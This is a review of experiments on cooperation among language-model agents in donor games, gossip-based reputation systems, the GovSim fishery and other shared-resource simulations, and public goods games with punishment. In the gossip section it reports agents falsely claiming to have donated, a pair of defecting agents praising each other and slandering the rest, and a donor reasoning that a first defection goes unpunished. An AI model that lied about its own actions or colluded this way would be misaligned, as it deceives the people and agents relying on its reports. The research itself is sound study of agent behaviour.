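Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop cooperative norms without being told to. Each run had 12 copies of one model, which started with 10 units each and alternated between donor and recipient for 12 rounds. The prompt told them to maximise their final units but did not reveal the number of rounds, which ruled out backward induction.

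Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeated to it at every decision. A donor also saw a short chain of past gifts. If the recipient was A, the donor saw what share of its units A had given to B in the previous round, what share B had given to C the round before, and what share C had given to D the round before that. Vallinder and Hughes chose this chain as the least information that would allow justified punishment to emerge.

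The experiment was meant to rule out direct reciprocity by never pairing the same agents twice. This is impossible over 12 rounds, because in a group of 12 agents that alternate roles, each agent has only six possible partners. But the prompt did not include an agent's own past dealings, so agents had little opportunity to repay a particular partner.

After 12 rounds the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote modified strategies, and every agent started the next game with 10 units. This continued for ten generations, with five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Recipients in the last round have an advantage, so each generation played twice with the roles swapped, and the average of the two scores decided who survived.

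The highest possible average is 30,720 units. If donors always give everything, a recipient ends the first round with 30 units, its own 10 plus 20 from the donation. It then gives away all 30, and its next partner, which has nothing left, receives 60. The recipient's total doubles in every later round, so after round 12 half the agents hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units each and the other half hold none.

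Because gifts compound, differences in generosity produce much larger differences in average wealth. The average would be only about 390 units if every donor always gave half, and about 5,400 if every donor always gave 80%. In a conference version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plotted the runs on scales that end at 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Even the best Claude run therefore reached no more than a fifth of the possible maximum.

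| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final units over ten generations | Rose in three runs of five | Rose in several runs, then crashed | Fell in all five runs |
| Average change in donations per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Encounters with punishment, when allowed | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment | More units | Far fewer units | Little change |

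The outcome for Claude seemed to depend on how generous the first generation was. On average, that generation gave 44% and 47% of its units in the two runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which a population ends in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if early generosity made no difference, the two least generous runs would be the two failures one time in ten.

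Selection may also have favoured generosity. Survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Claude may also tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one, and GPT-4o a stingier one. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this and could not rule it out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a control condition without selection.

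One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40% of its units and then give the average of the three gifts in the chain. A tenth-generation agent started at 62% and then gave a weighted average of the three gifts plus 19 percentage points, with 76% of the weight on A's gift, 19% on B's and 5% on C's. It had a separate rule for recipients that had given less than 24%, and even a recipient that had given nothing would get about a quarter of the donor's units. GPT-4o's strategies became less generous, with opening gifts of 6% or even 1% by the tenth generation.

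Vallinder and Hughes credit Claude with learning to use second-order information. When they showed donors only A's gift to B, without the earlier gifts in the chain, Claude's rise became smaller and Gemini's disappeared. But the weighted average treats justified punishment backwards. If B had been stingy, A had good reason to give B little, yet the formula makes the donor give A even less. The longer chain may have helped simply by showing how generous the population is in general, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes also mention.

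In a second version of the game, a donor could punish a recipient by giving up *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's. More of the Claude runs improved substantially than in the first version, although Claude agents punished in only a handful of several thousand encounters. Either the threat of punishment was enough, or the gain came from chance differences between small sets of runs. Gemini agents punished in one of every seven encounters, which made them much poorer.

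The developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Every population also consisted of copies of a single model, which makes it easier for a shared norm to become established.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a donor received an accurate record of the recipient's last gift. Real strangers more often rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* therefore let the recipient broadcast a message about the donor to everyone after each gift or refusal. The recipient picked one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote the message in its own words. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

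The donor gave up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Nine agents played 36 encounters, so each pair met only once and each agent was the donor only four times. The prompt told the agents that the game would never end and that each round counted 0.99 times as much as the one before. With public information, a self-interested agent can do well by cooperating if this discount factor, γ, is at least *c*/*b*, the ratio of the donor's loss to the recipient's gain, which here is 0.2.

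The table shows the share of decisions in which donors gave. Self-interested agents should never give in the first, third and fourth conditions. In the second, everyone giving and everyone refusing are both equilibria.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
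| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini gave when giving was in their long-term interest and almost never otherwise. Once gossip was possible, GPT-4o mini nearly always gave, whether or not it was in its interest. This adds to the evidence that reasoning doesn't make models selfish in every setting, since it made these two sensitive to whether cooperation would benefit them.

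The prompts encouraged giving by warning donors that the recipient's message would stay on a permanent public log and might affect how others treated them, and by explaining how to test whether a strategy is an equilibrium. When the team removed the explanation, DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini still gave in every encounter. Kimi K2's rate of giving fell from 73% to 46% and Llama's from 94% to 58%, while Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%.

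When the team added an agent that always defected, the other agents gave to it less often as it had more encounters. With most models, two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else still earned less than the honest agents.

Lying about oneself did more damage to cooperation. When donors could also broadcast reports on their own actions, giving fell from 69% to 0% for Qwen3, from 73% to 22% for Kimi K2 and from 94% to 15% for Llama, and these agents often claimed to have given when they had not. DeepSeek with reasoning kept giving and always told the truth. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that nobody could punish a defection in the first round because there was no history yet, although it also expected the recipient to report the defection truthfully.

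Public reviews had a similar benefit in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. DeepSeek sellers with reasoning chose to make high-quality goods 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. GPT-4o mini's market earned about the same with or without reviews.

Reputation can also spread without public broadcasts. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent considers how satisfied it is after each interaction, decides whether to gossip, and chooses one listener from its own record of relationships. Agents can therefore disagree about another agent's reputation, the condition that made stern judging fail in the mathematical model. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also objects that this system relies on altruistic agents that its designers included from the start.

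The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation shows that nobody gains by being the first to defect, but it has a gap familiar from image scoring. In the strategy it uses, donors refuse anyone whom a message has called a defector, and recipients report only whether the donor gave. Refusing a known defector would therefore get a donor labeled a defector too, so the donor would do better to give. Closing the gap would require messages that explain why a donor refused, such as free text instead of a bare label.

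### How models judge a refusal

Whether such messages would help depends on how models judge justified refusals. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which a donor helps or refuses to help a recipient. Each prompt included the recipient's reputation and asked whether the donor was now "good" or "bad".

Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but the models disagreed about refusing one. Earlier and smaller models usually judged it bad, as in image scoring, while newer and larger ones were closer to simple standing, under which it is justified. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. When the team told some of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, their judgments moved towards image scoring, although simple standing and stern judging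 support more cooperation when reputations are public.

In these results, the language models judge players but make no donations. The cooperation rates come from a mathematical model in which every person accepts one language model's opinion.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to groups, using a public goods game with three players. It reports that the most robust norms for keeping cooperation stable share a rule, "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player with a good reputation contributes if both co-players are good and withholds if exactly one is bad. The case of one bad co-player matters most because groups rarely contain two in a population that mostly cooperates.

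Wei and colleagues then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each possible action 50 times, with neutral labels for the two actions. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring does. Background information, such as the features of the eight stable norms or a statement that defection is sometimes acceptable, made them more likely to approve of withholding when both co-players were bad. With one bad co-player, they approved of withholding in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to act as judges of reputation.

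### Records that agents misread

Agents that play the game also make poor use of records. When Tewolde and colleagues gave agents a new partner every round and showed them that partner's recent moves, welfare rose much less than it did with a fixed partner. Adding the moves of the partner's earlier partners, which an agent needs to recognise a justified refusal, made the result slightly worse.

Their agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In their written reasoning in this setting, the agents never cited reciprocity, but 58% of the time they mentioned uncertainty about what the other players would do.

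Some agents also overlook how their own choices affect their reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donor explained its refusal by saying that the game had no way to reward or punish it later, although the recipient was about to write to everyone.

Several differences could explain why the gossip experiments produced much more cooperation than the experiments with bare records. In the gossip experiments, recipients got five times what the donor gave up rather than twice, all the agents ran on the same model, and agents were told that a reputation could have consequences. The wording of the messages probably mattered too. In a separate test, when agents could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they were told which number meant approval, and even then several models cooperated less than with free text.

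## Sharing a resource: talk, norms and newcomers

In the donor game, an agent that refuses to give harms one recipient at a time. When several agents share a stock of fish, grass or clean water, one agent's greed harms the whole group, and eventually the greedy agent too. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource, meaning that everyone in the group can draw on it and whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others. In 1968 Garrett Hardin called the ruin that follows from unrestrained use the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later studied how real communities avoid it by making their own rules.

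In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents can do the same. Several teams have since rerun or extended their simulation, GovSim.

### The arithmetic of the lake

In GovSim's main version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps.

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch of 0 to 100 tons. The program carries out the five choices together. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands out the tons at random until none are left.
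2. A mayor, voiced by the program, announces how much each agent caught.
3. The agents talk freely in a group chat, and each writes down what it wants to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

A run lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. Each ton earns an agent $1,000, and the prompt tells each agent to optimise its long-run income. The prompt does not mention a last month, so the agents cannot reason backwards from one.

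Let *h* be the stock at the start of a month and *x* the group's total catch. The stock does not shrink if 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, so *x* can be at most *h*/2. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Over 12 months the group can take 600 tons, or 120 per agent. Piatti and colleagues measure efficiency as the group's actual total divided by 600.

If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the group catches all 100 tons and the run ends with an efficiency of 100/600, or 16.7%.

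Taking slightly too much is a social dilemma. Suppose one of five agents takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group can catch only 48 tons the next month, instead of 50, if the lake is to refill. If all five share that two-ton cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, so the agent that overfished is 0.6 tons ahead and the others are each 0.4 behind.

Emptying the lake is a different kind of failure because it hurts even a selfish agent with a long horizon. An agent that takes 20 tons and then has nothing left to fish earns a sixth of what steady fishing would bring. Even if it took 60 tons while the others took 10 each, it would earn only half. Overfishing makes sense, however, for an agent that expects the others to take everything, since they would take any fish it left.

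### The first results

GovSim also has a pasture version, where shepherds put flocks on 100 hectares of grass, and a pollution version, where factory owners pollute a river. The arithmetic is the same in all three. Each model played with copies of itself, five times in each version. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
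|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

No other model survived a single run. Ten of them, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and the Llama and Mistral models, averaged between 16.7% and 17.1% efficiency, so they usually took the whole resource almost at once. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results are now useful mainly as a baseline for later models.

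The lake was the easiest version for most models. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because an agent there has to track only the fish, whereas the other versions link two quantities, such as sheep and grass. A model that can manage a lake may therefore be unable to manage a river, even when the arithmetic is the same.

Survival also doesn't fully measure how well agents manage a resource. GPT-4o kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run but caught only 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120, while GPT-4 Turbo caught 109.

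### What talk changed

Talk can help GovSim's agents agree on a limit because they meet again every month and can see whether the others kept to it. In one chat among GPT-4 agents that had just caught 49 tons, one warned that the group had left little margin, and another proposed a group limit of 40 tons. Negotiation of this kind made up more than half of what the agents wrote, while rebukes and excuses made up only about 1%. GPT-4 Turbo classified the messages, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time.

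Piatti and colleagues then removed the chat for the four models that had survived most often. Across their published results, over-use (the share of individual catches above the sustainable level) averaged roughly 24% with chat and 45% without it.

The survival benefit of talking is less certain. Groups that could not talk lasted about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o agents fished above the limit in 32% of their catches when they could not talk, compared with 0.4% when they could, yet the lake lasted 12 months either way. In the pollution version, removing talk cut GPT-4o's average survival from 9.2 months to 2.4, but Claude 3 Opus agents kept the river going longer when they could not talk.

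Talk also comes too late for many groups, because the agents choose their first catch before anyone has spoken. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left to negotiate over.

### Why groups empty the lake

Agents may empty the lake because they get the arithmetic wrong, never consider next month, understand the consequences but don't care, or expect the others to grab everything. The outcome is the same in each case, so it doesn't reveal the cause. Piatti and colleagues mainly blame agents' inability to simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions on the group.

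Piatti and colleagues' remedy was universalization, a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" They added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The program calculated this amount, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. With the added sentence, groups survived four months longer on average, each agent gained 29 more tons and efficiency rose by 24%. These averages exclude the two cases where groups already survived as long as possible. Claude 3 Opus was not tested because of its cost.

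The models also took short test problems, 150 for each skill. In one test, a model had to work out the largest sustainable catch per agent, assuming that all five caught the same amount. In another, it only had to say how much it would catch, without talking to anyone first. The table compares these scores with survival in the lake version.

| Model | Works out the sustainable catch | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months survived | Months survived with the added sentence |
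|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 94% | 45% | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku could seldom calculate the limit, which the added sentence supplied. Llama 3 70B always calculated it correctly when asked but almost never used it when fishing, so the sentence probably helped Llama by making it consider the next month. The sentence also gave all five agents the same limit before any of them had spoken, which may have made each more confident that the others would keep to it.

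Neither failure looks much like selfishness. The added sentence contains no threat of a penalty or appeal to kindness, so an agent that knowingly put its own catch first would have had little reason to change. GPT-4o's agents had made the opposite error, fishing too little, and the sentence raised their catch in the lake from 71 to 117 tons each.

The sentence did not always work. With it, Llama 3 70B survived all 12 months in the lake and pollution versions but still ruined the pasture in the first month.

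Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that the sentence helps and found that most of the gain came from its number rather than its moral principle. Across a wider set of prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried versions of the principle at different levels of abstraction, as well as the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

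The remedy depends on why an agent overfishes. An agent that miscounts needs to be given the correct number or run on a better model. One that ignores next month needs a prompt or training that makes it look ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. An agent that understands all this and overfishes anyway needs a change in its payoffs, such as a penalty or a binding agreement.

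A fourth remedy is a credible signal that the others will hold back, which may be enough when the agents' only problem is distrust. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats over-use of a shared energy reserve as a coordination failure that defeats the agents' own goals. It cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by coordinating.

### Replications with newer models

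*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the lake version three times for each of eight original models. As before, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months, while the Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 groups collapsed within two months. The universalization sentence again helped several of the weaker models avoid collapse, though not the two smallest Llama 2 models.

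Among the models new to GovSim, DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month, but managed it perfectly with the added sentence. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to what it can do when someone points out the limit.

Later replications weakened the claim that only the largest models succeed. Van Erven and colleagues confirmed that larger models did better among those in the original study. But they also found that models with reasoning-oriented training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, outperformed general-purpose models of similar size, though they used more computation. Silverio and colleagues found that a model with about 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, sustained the resource in their tests.

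This seems to conflict with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning makes models keep their points in one-shot games. The difference probably comes from the game, because a model working out how to earn the most from a lake over many months has reason to leave fish in it.

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story and the language of the prompts. With Japanese prompts, DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11, and GPT-4o mini collapsed in the first month. These results showed no sign that a language associated with a collectivist culture made the models more cooperative.

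The story framing the task had a larger effect. In a version with the same mathematics, housemates have to clear away trash before it makes their home unlivable. Eight of the 11 models succeeded in every run of this version, compared with three in the fishing version. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing.

Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The difference could instead come from a tendency to output large numbers by default. A model with that tendency would fail the lake version, where a large number is selfish, and pass the trash version, where it is cooperative.

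### Newcomers and weaker partners

No agent in these groups had a reason to be greedy. To test the effect of one that did, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth with no record of those months. Its prompt described a newcomer who wanted to expand a fishing business, was willing to break the rules and did not care whether any fish remained. The other four agents' prompt described them as locals who cared about their village.

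The survival rate fell from 53.3% (eight of 15 runs) to 33.3% (five of 15). Every group still survived in the lake version, but the rate dropped from 20% to 0% in the pasture version and from 40% to 0% in the pollution version. In one lake run, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then cut back after the others talked to it about the limit.

A truly indifferent newcomer would have had no reason to cut back, so talk overrode part of its instructions. That is encouraging for the group, but it also means the test was milder than its prompt suggests, because a model trained to be agreeable is an imperfect stand-in for a determined free-rider.

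The newcomer may even have improved the group's use of the lake. Piatti and colleagues compare the 81 tons caught per agent in these runs with 109 tons in groups without a newcomer, but the 109 tons matches GPT-4 Turbo's results. GPT-4o groups without a newcomer had caught only 71 tons per agent, so the newcomer probably took fish that the other agents, being cautious, would have left.

A weaker model can do the same damage without being told to be greedy. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which always sustained the lake, with GPT-4o mini, which always emptied it.

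| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o mini agents | Months survived | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 79.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 35.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 19.7% |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 16.7% |

In one of the chats, a GPT-4o mini agent that had just caught 20 tons admitted that the lake could not recover if everyone did the same, and agreed to take 10 next month. Whether this helps depends on how many fish are left. If each GPT-4o mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek agent takes 10, the next month's lake holds 80 tons instead of 100 with one GPT-4o mini agent, 60 with two and 40 with three. The DeepSeek agents repaired the damage by fishing less than their share, but they could not do so when there were more heavy fishers.

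Good partners don't guarantee that a group will sustain the resource either. Four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, though groups made up only of GPT-4 Turbo agents managed the lake perfectly in the same study. Curvo and colleagues suggest mixing large and small models to save computing power, but the only reliable mix had four strong agents out of five.

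### Norms without a formula

GovSim's prompt gives agents the lake's capacity, the doubling rule and a worked example with 90 tons. People who share a resource rarely have such exact information, and a model that does may recall the solution to a familiar problem instead of finding one. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore built a fishery whose agents have no payoff formula and must learn from what happens.

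Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the stock of fish. The lake regrows fastest when it is half full, but even then it regains only 5% of its capacity per round in the harsh version and 15% in the rich one, compared with 50% in GovSim. Agents use up a fixed amount every round and starve if their savings run out, so fishing too little is also dangerous. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves or after 50 rounds.

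Agents see their own recent results, the state of the lake and how a few of their peers have done, which allows social learning because they can adopt the habits of peers who earn more. They can also pay to punish one another. Each agent proposes a norm in a sentence or so, all of them vote, and the program sends the winning text to everyone. This replaces a long chat and takes two calls to the model per agent per round, which makes larger groups practical.

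Gupta and colleagues started each agent with an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. Seven models played in groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed, with ten runs per condition.

In the harsh lake, most groups collapsed early. Altruistic groups lasted longer when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, but the smaller models overfished whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich lake, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes fished too little and starved. Fishing less is therefore not always more cooperative, since it can starve agents without helping anyone else.

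In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model, often reaching the 50-round limit. It adjusted its target early and cautiously raised it later. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on a conservative norm, kept to it and lasted about 30 rounds. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich lake, and the mix of starting beliefs for only 2%.

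To find out what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

- Without voting or any view of their peers' results, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average.
- With only the peers' results, they lasted 17.6.
- With only the vote, they lasted 27.1, and 38.2 if they had started with selfish beliefs.

Gupta and colleagues compare these figures with an average of 21.0. The sample sizes suggest that this average covers all versions of the experiment. If so, the full design, with both voting and social learning, lasted about 23 rounds. Either way, voting alone did better than voting combined with social learning.

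This makes sense in a fishery, where the agent with the best results this month is often the one that took too much. A group that copies success therefore learns to overfish until the damage is visible in the stock. A norm that everyone has voted for avoids that problem. The gain from voting depended on the model, though. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3. Those two models were built to reason at length, which again suggests that a shared norm helps most when the agents can work out a good one.

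### Leaders, laws and a lake that is too small

Norms of this kind rely on agents choosing to follow them. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added leaders to a shared-resource game and compared elected leaders with fixed or appointed ones and with none. Groups with elected leaders had the best welfare and survival, and agents oriented towards the group's reward were elected most often. The leader guided the discussion, but each agent still chose its own catch.

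In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents pass laws that the simulation enforces. After each harvest in a GovSim-style fishery, agents can write a rule as a short computer program. The program can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker tests each proposal and shows what it would do, and the rule takes effect if a majority votes for it.

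Rehm used eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. Every agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover that. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a round, more than the 35 that five agents need. With talk alone, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75.0% with laws. The difference is less convincing after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* rises from 0.035 to 0.21).

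Rehm then shrank the lake until it could supply only 28 tons a round. That is too little to feed five agents, so the group must use savings from earlier rounds, lose members or starve. None of the groups without laws avoided starvation, and only 2.5% of those with laws did. Either having the agents reason at length or starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised that figure to 27.5%. Agents that reasoned at length passed more laws that reduced the group's size. Of the 40 groups that began with a treasury, ten shared out enough to keep all five members, and one more avoided starvation with a smaller group.

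The agents often found a solution but rejected it. Laws that expelled a named member made up 17% of proposals across all three sizes of lake, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. Qwen 3.5 122B's votes showed a conflict of interest. It voted for its own law 85% of the time when the checker showed that the law would expel another agent, and 3% of the time when the law would expel Qwen itself.

The wording of the choice influenced votes as much as the interests at stake. In a controlled test, Rehm showed voters versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when it named the victim and took effect at once, and 55% of the time when it named nobody and would take effect in a later crisis. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. With the smallest lake, adding a sentence about duty to the community led agents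 to accept their own expulsion in 91% of votes, while a sentence telling them to act in their own interest cut this to 2.5%.

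## Punishing free-riders

In Rehm's fishery, the simulation enforced the laws that agents passed. Without such an enforcer, group members have to discipline each other at their own expense, which economists call costly punishment. In a public goods game with punishment, each player sees what the others gave after everyone has contributed, and can spend some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's.

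### Why selfish players would not punish

In a game with four players who each have 20 tokens, every token put in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 12. If each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, five tokens take away 15, so the free-rider loses more than it gained. If the free-rider then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, the other three players gain 8 tokens each, or 24 in total, after spending 5 on punishment.

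Each of the three would still prefer to leave the punishing to the other two. Punishing benefits the group, so players can free-ride on it just as they can on contributions to the pool, which is the same second-order free-rider problem as in the donor game. In the last round, or among players who will not meet again, a player gains nothing by punishing, so selfish players don't do it. Potential free-riders expect this, and the option to punish doesn't change what anyone contributes.

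### What people do

People behave very differently. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play this four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group and others changed groups every round. In fixed groups, the average contribution in the last round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. Among students who changed groups, it was 1.9 without punishment and 12.3 with it, although punishers had almost no chance of benefiting later.

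The students punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the average of the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which makes the threat of punishment credible because an angry player will pay to punish. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than they did without punishment, but by the last round they earned 10% to 20% more.

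In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of only one group could punish and reward each other. Only 37% chose this group in the first round, but 93% did in the last. Its members earned less than the others before round five and more afterwards.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result met all their criteria for replication in five laboratories and was weaker in the other two. Only 16% to 30% of high contributors in the sanctioning group punished low contributors, so a minority of punishers can be enough.

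### Agents that choose their group

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of three steps each.

1. Each agent joins the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Its group's pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and is split equally among the group's members.
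3. Members of the sanctioning group see one another's contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three from the target. Agents keep what they don't spend.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt does not include a goal. Agents cannot talk, and the program shuffles their names every round, so they cannot build individual reputations.

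The table covers all nine models and settings. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column estimates, from the published averages, how far earnings fell short of what agents would have earned without punishment. Agents that contributed *c* tokens on average would have earned 40 + 0.6*c*. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment leaves the group four tokens poorer.

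| Model | Average contribution | Tokens earned per round | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Estimated loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% | 0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0% | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 30% | 10.6 |
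| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 7% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 51% | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 69% | 3.4 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The four ordinary models cooperated more over time, while o1-mini defected more and more until contributions collapsed. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini kept contributions near 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperation and defection, though each was run only once because of cost.

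People punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, but every model rewarded more than it punished, including Llama, whose contributions matched the human average of 18.3 tokens. Favoring rewards probably raised the groups' earnings. GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, earned the most, even though Llama contributed five more tokens per round. O3-mini at high reasoning contributed more than any other reasoning model but earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed, because the losses from punishment exceeded the gains from cooperation.

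It is doubtful that sanctions caused Llama's cooperation. People moved to the sanctioning group gradually, after seeing how it performed, while Llama chose it almost every time from the start. Llama also contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the pool grew by a factor of 1.2 or 2.5, and when a punishment token removed only one token instead of three. Every run offered a sanctioning group, so the experiment does not show how much the models would have contributed without one.

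### The written reasons

Each agent explained every decision in writing. GPT-4o then labelled the explanations using 15 categories, such as payoff maximisation, fostering cooperation, risk aversion and free-riding, and could give one explanation several labels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand.

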